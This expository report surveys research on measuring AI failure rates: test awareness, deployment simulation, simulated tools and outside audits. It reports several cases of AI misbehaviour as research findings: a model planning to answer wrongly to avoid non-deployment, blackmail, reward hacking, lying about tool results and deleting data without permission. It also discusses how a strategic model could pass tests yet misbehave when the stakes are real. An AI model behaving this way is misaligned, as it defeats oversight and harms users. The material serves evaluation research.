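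An explicit remark about being tested may not affect what the model does next, but it clearly did in an example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce. Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, and planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics, and submitted the right answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

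A model's remarks about testing can still be common enough to make evaluators distrust their results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because it so often mentioned being tested.

Unspoken recognition is harder to measure because asking the model about it changes the prompt. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning testing in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activations, using ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method called the Jacobian Lens, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these methods predicted the symbol reliably better than chance.

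The symbol is also an imperfect measure of whether the model recognises a test. With no special instructions, the trained model used it on 90.8% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but never on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original model's outputs had mentioned being evaluated in 14% of its HarmBench runs, so the training probably taught the model to flag exam questions more reliably than safety tests.

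### GPT-5.2 in tests, real traffic and replayed traffic

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, in conventional tests and in replayed traffic, where the model writes a new reply to the opening of a real conversation. The conventional tests included public and private ones and covered alignment, coding and mathematics.

They used three measures. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as a test or real use. For the second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. The third measured metagaming, which is any reasoning about the oversight process, such as what an evaluator would like to see.

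| Measure | Conventional tests | Real traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% | 5.12% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.80% in alignment tests, none found in ability tests | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic |

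The 5.12% comes from Digital Today, a Korean news site. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) rounds it to 5.1%.

The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of the prompt's format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to create a file called solution.py. This explains how it could recognise private tests, which it is unlikely to have seen in training. Most of its false alarms in real traffic seem to have involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

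The detector was given the whole transcript and asked directly whether it came from a test. GPT-5.2 had neither while it was working, so the near-perfect detection rate does not mean that it believed it was in a test nearly every time. Metagaming is a closer measure of what could bias a failure rate. It appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in the alignment tests, and monitors judged that it influenced the model's decisions more often there than in replayed traffic.

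The close match between real and replayed traffic was measured with GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model would have to continue from an older model's replies. Li and colleagues found that every judge model they tested rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like real use. Which model produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in such ratings, and this share stayed between 8.4% and 11.3% when they regenerated up to nine of the last messages with a different model. An older model's style could therefore make a replayed conversation look more or less like a test to the new model.

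### Changing what a model believes

To estimate *t* − *u*, researchers have to change a model's belief about being tested without changing anything else. The easiest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' values bias their answers, reran one of its experiments with a note at the start of each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The paper argues that the note would have made no difference if models had already believed this, and concludes that hidden awareness of testing is unlikely to have caused the original bias.

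Telling a model that it is being tested doesn't guarantee that it will believe so. When Donnelly and colleagues told their trained model that it was in an evaluation, it used the § symbol on 94.3% of HarmBench requests, up from 5.0%. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require several steps and tools, the same statement raised the figure only from zero to 6.3%. Either the statement had less effect on the model's belief during long tasks, or the symbol stopped tracking that belief. An evaluator who found no change in behaviour on such tasks could not tell whether awareness of the test had no effect or the statement had failed to make the model aware.

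Other researchers have edited the model's reasoning, and Donnelly and colleagues report mixed results from doing so. Schoen and colleagues inserted or deleted thoughts about being tested, which changed how often models acted covertly. But Knecht and colleagues found that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

A third approach is to alter the model's internal activity, and the newest of these experiments shows how hard it is to change only the model's belief that it is being tested. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B and versions of OLMo 3, another open model. They looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the same reasoning, then fixed each one at its average value for the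 other sentences. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced the share of runs in which the models mentioned a test from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the benchmark, to at most 1.4% on any benchmark in the main experiments.

QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, including on a fixed set of questions where it never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. On these questions, holding 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. The drop in refusals therefore may not be evidence that the model had been refusing partly because it suspected a test.

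The researchers then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. By comparing the results, they could divide up the drop in refusals:

| Source of the drop in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Direct effect on refusal | 48% to 57% |
| Missing remarks about being tested | 4% to 10% |
| Unspoken awareness and other internal changes | 39% to 47% |

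In this model, then, at least about half of the drop would have happened even if the intervention had left beliefs about testing unchanged.

Feng and colleagues examined this split in only one model and for only one behaviour, so we can't assume the same proportions hold elsewhere. But the result casts doubt on the usual interpretation of such experiments. The 7% blackmail rate for Sonnet 4.5, for instance, also came from suppressing the model's internal representations. The suppression could have directly caused some of the increase, in which case 7% is not the rate at which the model would blackmail if it simply believed the situation was real.

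### Simulating an agent's tools

If evaluators can't reliably remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested, they can try to make the test more realistic. Replaying real conversations does this for chat, but coding agents are harder to test realistically because one run can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and online services that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would risk causing the harm evaluators want to predict, such as leaking data or deleting files.

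Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tools' responses instead. They worked from about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 then redid the work, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- **The original run.** If GPT-5.5 made the same tool call as GPT-5.4 had, the simulator could return the same result, including any temporary outage. For a similar call, it could make up a plausible variation.
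- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator could execute commands on a copy and report what happened.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** Entries from other runs showed what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator could look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

In the realism test, a judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the start of a run and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

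The judge could often spot a fake, picking correctly 88.4% of the time before the simulator got the aids. Unlike GPT-5.5, it could also compare the simulation with the real thing. But GPT-5.5 is the newer model, and it could probe its surroundings by running commands, whereas the judge could only read. The researchers had also spent eight rounds tuning the simulator to beat this kind of judge, though they improved the judge as well. A different judge might still notice flaws that this one missed.

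Even a perfect score from a good judge would not show that the simulation preserves the failure rate. Suppose all of an agent's serious failures follow one kind of outage that affects one run in 1,000, and the simulator never reproduces it. If the judge spotted the fake in all of those runs and guessed in the rest, it would still pick the simulated version as the real one 49.95% of the time, even though the simulation would show no serious failures. An unrealistic simulation can also preserve the rate if its flaws don't affect whether the agent misbehaves.

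The direct check is to simulate a model already in use and compare its failure rates with the real ones. OpenAI did this by having GPT-5.4 redo its own Codex runs, and says the rates of misaligned behaviour matched those in the real runs "just about, within error bars". This is better evidence than the judge's 49.5%, but it covers only failures that happen often enough to be counted. The simulator's task was also easier than it would be with a new model, because a model repeating its own work will make many of the same tool calls. When a new model takes a different route, the simulator has less of the original run to copy.

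### What a test would cost to build

Even a realistic simulation may not fool a very capable model. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, an essay on the limits of testing before release, argues that such a model can recognise a test by estimating how much the situation would cost to fake and whether any evaluator would pay that much, without looking for flaws in the simulation.

The argument assumes a model that is capable, has goals its developers would reject, plans ahead and knows roughly how companies test AI. Such a model could behave well by default and misbehave only in situations that would be too expensive to fake. If someone claims to control a nuclear arsenal and asks whether to threaten the world, the model should assume a test, because the message took a minute to write. An agent helping to build the next AI system at a large company might see years of consistent research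 data, internal messages and working computer clusters. Faking all of that would cost an outsider an enormous amount. Developers build powerful models for work like this, so a model can expect such an opportunity.

In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, an AI company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, and gives it 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it was being tested, passing every test cuts the probability that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant would recognise every test and behave well, it would be as certain to pass as an aligned one, so passing leaves the probability at 50%.

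The most promising countermeasure, according to the essay, is to test models on real work. An AI company that wants to know whether a model would sabotage its research already has the data it needs and can replay tasks its staff assigned. If a model can't tell these tests from real use, it must fail equally often in both, however strategic it is. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure would then put the real failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

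That limit may not be low enough if a single failure would be a disaster. If the assistant can't tell tests from use and misbehaves at random about once in 4,200 tasks, it has a 79% chance of passing all 1,000 tests and a 91% chance of misbehaving at least once in the 10,000 uses that follow. The chance of both is 72%. More tests would lower that figure, but only if the assistant still couldn't tell them from use.

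A test may not look real to the model, because it has to prevent real consequences. In the essay's example, a researcher replays a request for help with a grant proposal to see whether a model would sabotage it. By then the deadline has probably passed, and the model could find a confirmation email in the researcher's inbox showing that the proposal has already gone in. Evaluators can remove such clues from a small task like this, but doing the same for a year of a company's research would be hard.

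Evaluators could also limit what the model can find out, but this works only if the same limits apply after release. If a model has internet access only after release, it can infer from having access that the situation is real. According to the essay, companies probably wouldn't accept such limits for important work, which usually requires a lot of information.

The cost argument matters much more for rare, deliberate catastrophes than for the failures that make up most of a measured failure rate. A model that misreports its search results to ordinary users is not waiting for an opportunity that would be too expensive for testers to fake. The essay states that its conclusion depends on the kind of model it assumes, and that testing still catches failures that are not strategic.

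### Real use that looks artificial

Another objection is that making tests look natural could make them less representative, because real use is often strange. Developers leave coding agents running unattended overnight in loops that repeat the same prompt until the task is finished. Google's instructions for its Gemini command-line tool include a warning in capital letters about using too many tokens. Agents also run in broken setups, where a tool keeps failing or the model gets stuck repeating itself. Removing all pressure and oddity from a test would leave out such situations.

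Models can also mistake real use for a test or a fiction. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, the model accused him of faking the evidence. GPT-5.2's detector labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, which would be about 5.4 million a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. If a model behaves more recklessly when it treats a conversation as unreal, some of these users will be exposed to that behaviour. These conversations are the share *b* in the formula for the bias, and their failures belong in the real failure rate.

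Real work sometimes includes situations that would seem far-fetched in a written test. In ordinary coding work at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 once set a configuration variable whose name included a warning that anyone using it for another purpose would be fired. Defenders of contrived scenarios could use such cases to argue that their tests are more realistic than critics admit, which is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses a scenario just because it seems odd. But such cases don't show how common any particular strange situation is.

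The best reply to the objection is that a realistic test should match the mix of real situations, including the odd ones, rather than an evaluator's idea of what looks natural. Sampling from real use does this, because loops, broken tools and shouted instructions appear as often as they do in practice. But it works only for the kinds of use in the sample. The ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues replayed left out Codex and all use through OpenAI's programming interface, where many of the strangest setups probably are. The Codex study filled part of that gap, but only with runs by OpenAI's own employees.

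## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A developer that already has a model in service can estimate a new model's failure rates before release by giving the new model the openings of real conversations and grading its replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Because the sample includes situations in roughly the proportions they occur in real use, the share of bad replies estimates how often the new model will fail in use. The developer can also check the estimate against real traffic after release. Williams and colleagues did this for several OpenAI models, with mixed results.

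### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
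4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the grading instructions for every kind on it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The simulation covers one reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would respond or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

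Freezing the graders stops researchers from changing the definition of failure after they know the outcome, but it doesn't make the graders accurate. If a grader wrongly flags 50 harmless replies per 100,000 in both the replays and real traffic, the forecast will match the later measurement, and both will be too high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a possible example: removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in the category for fabricated facts.

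### Data, categories and baselines

Williams and colleagues studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others.

All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, employees' conversations and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and OpenAI's programming interface. The forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. If a model tended to invent the contents of documents it couldn't open, for example, most cases would occur in the excluded conversations with attachments.

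The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, assisting self-harm and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty or poor conduct, such as lying about a tool's results or asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

They compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One uses OpenAI's difficult prompts and converts the scores into production rates with a curve fitted to earlier models, but it covers only nine of the categories. The other assumes that the new model will fail exactly as often as the previous one did, so it requires no testing of the new model.

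### Will a failure become more or less common?

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. With the other categories included, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

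Excluding the three extremism cases, where the score on the difficult prompts never changed, the prompts were right in seven of ten cases. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes for only one model, GPT-5.4, which accounts for four of the 13 cases, and analysed the other nine retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was right in all four cases and the prompts in two.

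For the 14 smaller changes in the same table of results, the simulation got the direction right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times. Some of these changes are too small to mean much, such as a fall in self-harm failures from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 replies. But before release, a developer can't know which real changes will be large and can see only the size of the predicted change. The simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in ten of those. It is still useful as a warning system, but less reliable than 12 out of 13 suggests.

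### How close were the predicted rates?

Across 20 categories and three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

Some failures are about a hundred times as common as others, so any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will achieve a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the actual rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts instead gives about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 either way.

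The two methods made their errors in different categories, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
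| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled. The simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly, while a forecast of no change would have missed the increase. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they became more common.

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, so a developer relying on them would have expected a safer model than the one it released. Besides fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the five concerned extremism, emotional dependence and the model's claims to have had real-world experiences.

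### The test against the previous model's rates

Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers registered a main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. For a forecast *p* and an observed rate *q*, the score per reply is

−(*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*))

and lower is better. Under this rule, common failures count for much more than rare ones. Predicting half the true rate costs about 100 times as much for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times.

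The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but worse on average. Without the fabricated facts category, it would have scored better on average too.

To test whether the simulation beats simply reusing the old rates, the researchers took the difference between the two methods' scores in each of the 20 categories. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so the researchers averaged the differences under all 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of assigning them plus and minus signs. In 66% of these, the average was at least as favourable to the simulation as the real result, which gives a *p*-value of 0.66. The test therefore provides no evidence that the simulation is better, but it doesn't show that the methods are equally good either, because a few common failures dominate the average.

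Williams and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-5.4 failed about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a prediction of no change was hard to beat. The simulation also has a fixed bias, which matters most where the real rate hardly changed. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

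The researchers stress the first group, where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, because large changes matter most for release decisions. But the comparison with the old rates is lopsided in this group, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in every category. OpenAI's blog post on the study presents that comparison only for this group.

A developer could combine the two methods by multiplying the old model's measured rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's, with both simulated on the same conversations. Any bias common to both simulations would then cancel out. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying their ratio to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. Over the nine categories with the necessary figures,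 the combined method would have had a median error of about 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the simulation and 1.4 for the old rates. This is weak evidence because it covers only nine categories and was calculated after the fact, but developers could test the method properly on the next release.

### Three versions of the registered test

Preregistration means filing predictions and the method of analysis in advance, so that researchers can't choose a flattering analysis after seeing the data. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

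Afterwards they found two mistakes. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were. They had also made a programming error in the estimates from difficult prompts. Correcting each mistake strengthened the method competing with the simulation. These are the *p*-values at each stage, where a low value favours the simulation:

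| Stage | Against the old rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation's final advantage over difficult prompts has a p-value just below 0.05. It scored better in six of nine categories. But the researchers corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they caution against calling the result confirmatory.

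Only the March forecasts were available before release, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method because the team still hadn't seen the outcomes, but they can't show what a developer would have known when deciding whether to release GPT-5.4.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

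forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations) × (rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations / actual rate)

The first ratio compares the same model on old and new conversations in the same replay environment, so it measures the effect of changed conversations. The second compares replays with real use on the same traffic, so it measures the effect of the replay environment. These effects can partly cancel. If the first ratio were 0.5 and the second 1.6, their product would be 0.8, and the forecast would be only 20% too low.

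Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers consider this encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict how people will use a new model.

The largest forecast error by far was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off arithmetic as a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but isn't what its developers wanted. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If changed conversations account for a factor of 2.5 at most, the replay environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that such errors arose mainly because the replays ran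 on different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

A developer can't calculate this split before release, because that requires conversations with the new model. The developer can only have the old model replay its own conversations and hope that the environment distorts the new model's behaviour similarly. Changed conversations may also have a larger effect in other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served the same product a few months apart, and the researchers warn against assuming the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. Failure rates also drift during a single release, so the researchers suggest sampling the most recent conversations.

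### The audit's detection limit

The forecasts cover known kinds of failure. For unknown kinds, Williams and colleagues registered a separate hypothesis that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new type of misalignment above a certain rate. They derived that rate from the sample size (about 700,000 replies), the number of occurrences the audit needs to find a type (at least ten), the number of new types (at most ten), and the chance of missing any of them (5%).

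Dividing the 5% equally among the ten types allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one. The chance of missing at least one type can't exceed the sum of these chances, so it is at most 5%. The detection limit is then the rate θ at which a sample of 700,000 would contain fewer than ten cases 0.5% of the time.

For rare events, the number of cases closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 700,000 × θ. The condition is

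e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005

which gives λ ≈ 20. In other words, a failure must be common enough to produce 20 cases on average before ten are almost certain to appear. The limit is therefore 20/700,000, or 0.00286%, about 1 in 35,000 replies. A failure half as common would reach ten cases only 54% of the time. At 100 million replies a day, a new kind of failure just below the limit would occur nearly 2,900 times a day.

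The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the assumption of perfect recall, meaning that the audit finds every type that occurs at least ten times. The assumed number of types matters little, since allowing for 100 new types would raise the limit only to about 0.0034%. But if the audit recognised only one case in ten and still needed ten recognised cases, the limit would rise tenfold, to 0.029%, and there would be no limit for a failure it never recognised.

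There is little evidence of good recall. The researchers' retrospective audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies found calculator hacking, but that was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the releases, and they describe the result as limited evidence.

An experiment in the GPT-5.5 card gives some reason for doubt, although it concerns a different monitor that reads transcripts of coding agents. OpenAI removed the description of a known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, then tested it on cases of that type that people had rated as severe. The monitor still flagged 95% of the cases as at least moderately serious, but it gave fewer than half of them the higher rating that usually leads a person to read the transcript.

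The limit also applies to the audit after release, which had more data than the simulation. OpenAI had only about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 to replay, so with the same assumptions, the simulation's limit is 20/200,000, or 1 in 10,000. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, the rate at which 200,000 replays would contain one case on average. One case may be enough to notice a problem but is far too few to estimate its rate.

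Even these limits assume that a failure is as common in the replays as in real use. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, or about three cases in 200,000 replays. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, the simulation would have produced too few cases to meet the audit's requirement of ten, even though the real rate of 35.2 per 100,000 was more than three times the simulation's nominal limit.

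### Rare failures and new uses

Under the ten-case rule, finding a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies would take about 200 million replays. Stratified sampling could reduce that number, but only if the developer has some idea which conversations are most likely to produce the failure.

More replays don't help with uses missing from the old conversations. Suppose a new model can operate a user's bank account, 2% of replies after release involve this, and the model makes a serious mistake in 1% of those. That adds 0.02 × 0.01, or 20 failures per 100,000 replies. This is more than the actual rate in half of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. The replays would show none of these failures, because nobody asked the old model to operate a bank account.

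Some failures might also emerge only over a long conversation with the new model. For example, it might gradually encourage a user's delusion over 30 messages. Each replay would start from the old model's replies, which may have been more careful, so the simulation would capture the new model's next reply but miss the build-up. OpenAI therefore recommends using deployment simulation alongside red teaming and other tests aimed at rare, severe failures.

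### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026, two days after the researchers first saw the GPT-5.4 outcomes. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5 and estimated that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would violate its harassment policy before any other safeguards took effect. The card calls the method "still experimental" and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

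OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of this more than sixfold drop must come from changes in how OpenAI measured the rate, because the same card predicts about as much disallowed content overall as for GPT-5.5 and does not list harassment among the significant changes. OpenAI says it had changed the simulation too much to fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic. The fifth step of the procedure therefore never produced a usable result for GPT-5.5.

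For Sol, OpenAI emphasised changes between two simulations rather than absolute rates. It predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and about 40% fewer bad mental health responses. It concluded that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 10% and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. With 20 categories, about two would appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

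The card also reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures cover only the replay environment, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts for Sol were. The simulation found no calculator hacking, which is encouraging if the replays now reproduce that behaviour properly. Given the earlier 21-fold underestimate, only real traffic can show whether the behaviour has gone.

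Real use supported one forecast about coding agents. Replays of OpenAI employees' work, with simulated tools, predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When employees began using Sol, OpenAI's monitoring found an increase of similar size. This supports using the method to compare two models on the company's own work, though some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of Sol.

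In September, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as seriously misaligned (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the two counts were independent, the difference would be almost four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The monitor did flag Astra more often for searching for credentials. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, so the match with real use was weaker than in the ChatGPT study. Astra's rate of serious flags was still lower when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed such awareness.

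Astra's lower flag rate is compatible with its higher attack rate in AISI's supply-chain scenarios, because OpenAI's employees probably don't often give a coding agent an almost impossible hacking exercise. OpenAI treats the replays as evidence about internal use and warns against reading them as a direct measure of risk in outside use.

### Screening at Nubank

Other companies can use simulation without trying to forecast exact rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents before they reach customers, and reports that a batch of 100 simulated runs takes less than ten minutes. The agent chooses its own tool calls, but tools that could change a customer's records return made-up responses. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration.

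A batch of 100 runs is large enough to find faults like these, which may affect a large share of conversations. It is too small to reliably find rare failures, since the failure rate could be as high as about 3% even if none of the 100 runs fails. Nubank uses the simulations to choose and improve candidates, then bases its deployment decisions on results with real customers.

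## Estimates by evaluators outside the company

OpenAI bases its forecasts on its own conversations and graders, and it decides which results to publish. Outside evaluators can reduce such dependence on a company by testing its models themselves, but they usually lack the data needed to estimate how often a failure occurs in real use.

### What independence adds

An outside evaluator can write scenarios the developer has never seen, so the developer can't have trained the model on close imitations of them. Outsiders also bring specialist knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

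An outside evaluator also decides what counts as a failure. A company's frozen grader can make the same mistake before and after release without anyone noticing. A grader written by someone else would probably make different mistakes, and when the two graders disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

Independence can also affect which failure rates the public sees. A company that tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour could publish only the 15 rates that look best. An evaluator who is free to publish can report the other five, but not all evaluators are. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

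*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the nonprofit METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The reviewers worked only from the report itself. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in a company's argument, but the reviewers can't count the failures again themselves.

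Outside evaluators rarely see real traffic, because users' conversations are private. Most can't read a model's raw reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out an answer. They also tend to get the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and that tests just before release could not have caught it.

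### Two companies test each other's models

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

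Each company chose tests that the other had not designed its models to pass, so the exchange could reveal weaknesses that a developer's own tests had missed. It could not show how common those weaknesses were, because neither company had the other's user conversations. The factual questions were difficult, and the models had to answer them without searching the web, so the 70% is not the share of users Claude refused to answer. The companies also tested each other's models through programming interfaces with some safeguards relaxed, so they weren't testing the products that most people use.

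### Replaying public conversations

An evaluator who can't get private conversations can try public ones, such as WildChat, a collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to let them publish the conversations without identifying details. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat could replace recent private data in a deployment simulation. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, so they could check the results against real failure rates.

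They sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had newer OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each. They then compared the failure rates in those replies with estimates from at least roughly 200,000 real conversations per model. By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 could miss failures rarer than about 3 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues report that, for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, errors of that size would give an estimate of about 4 or 24 with WildChat, and about 6 or 18 with the OpenAI conversations. WildChat's public conversations are two to three years old and give less accurate estimates, but they are still of some use.

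The blog post by Sheahan and Carroll also covers o3 and GPT-5, so some of its figures differ from those in the paper. Across the five models, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. With an error that large, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 could be estimated at anywhere from about 1 to 110. An evaluator could tell a very common failure from a very rare one, but couldn't reliably say whether a failure affects 5 or 20 replies in 100,000.

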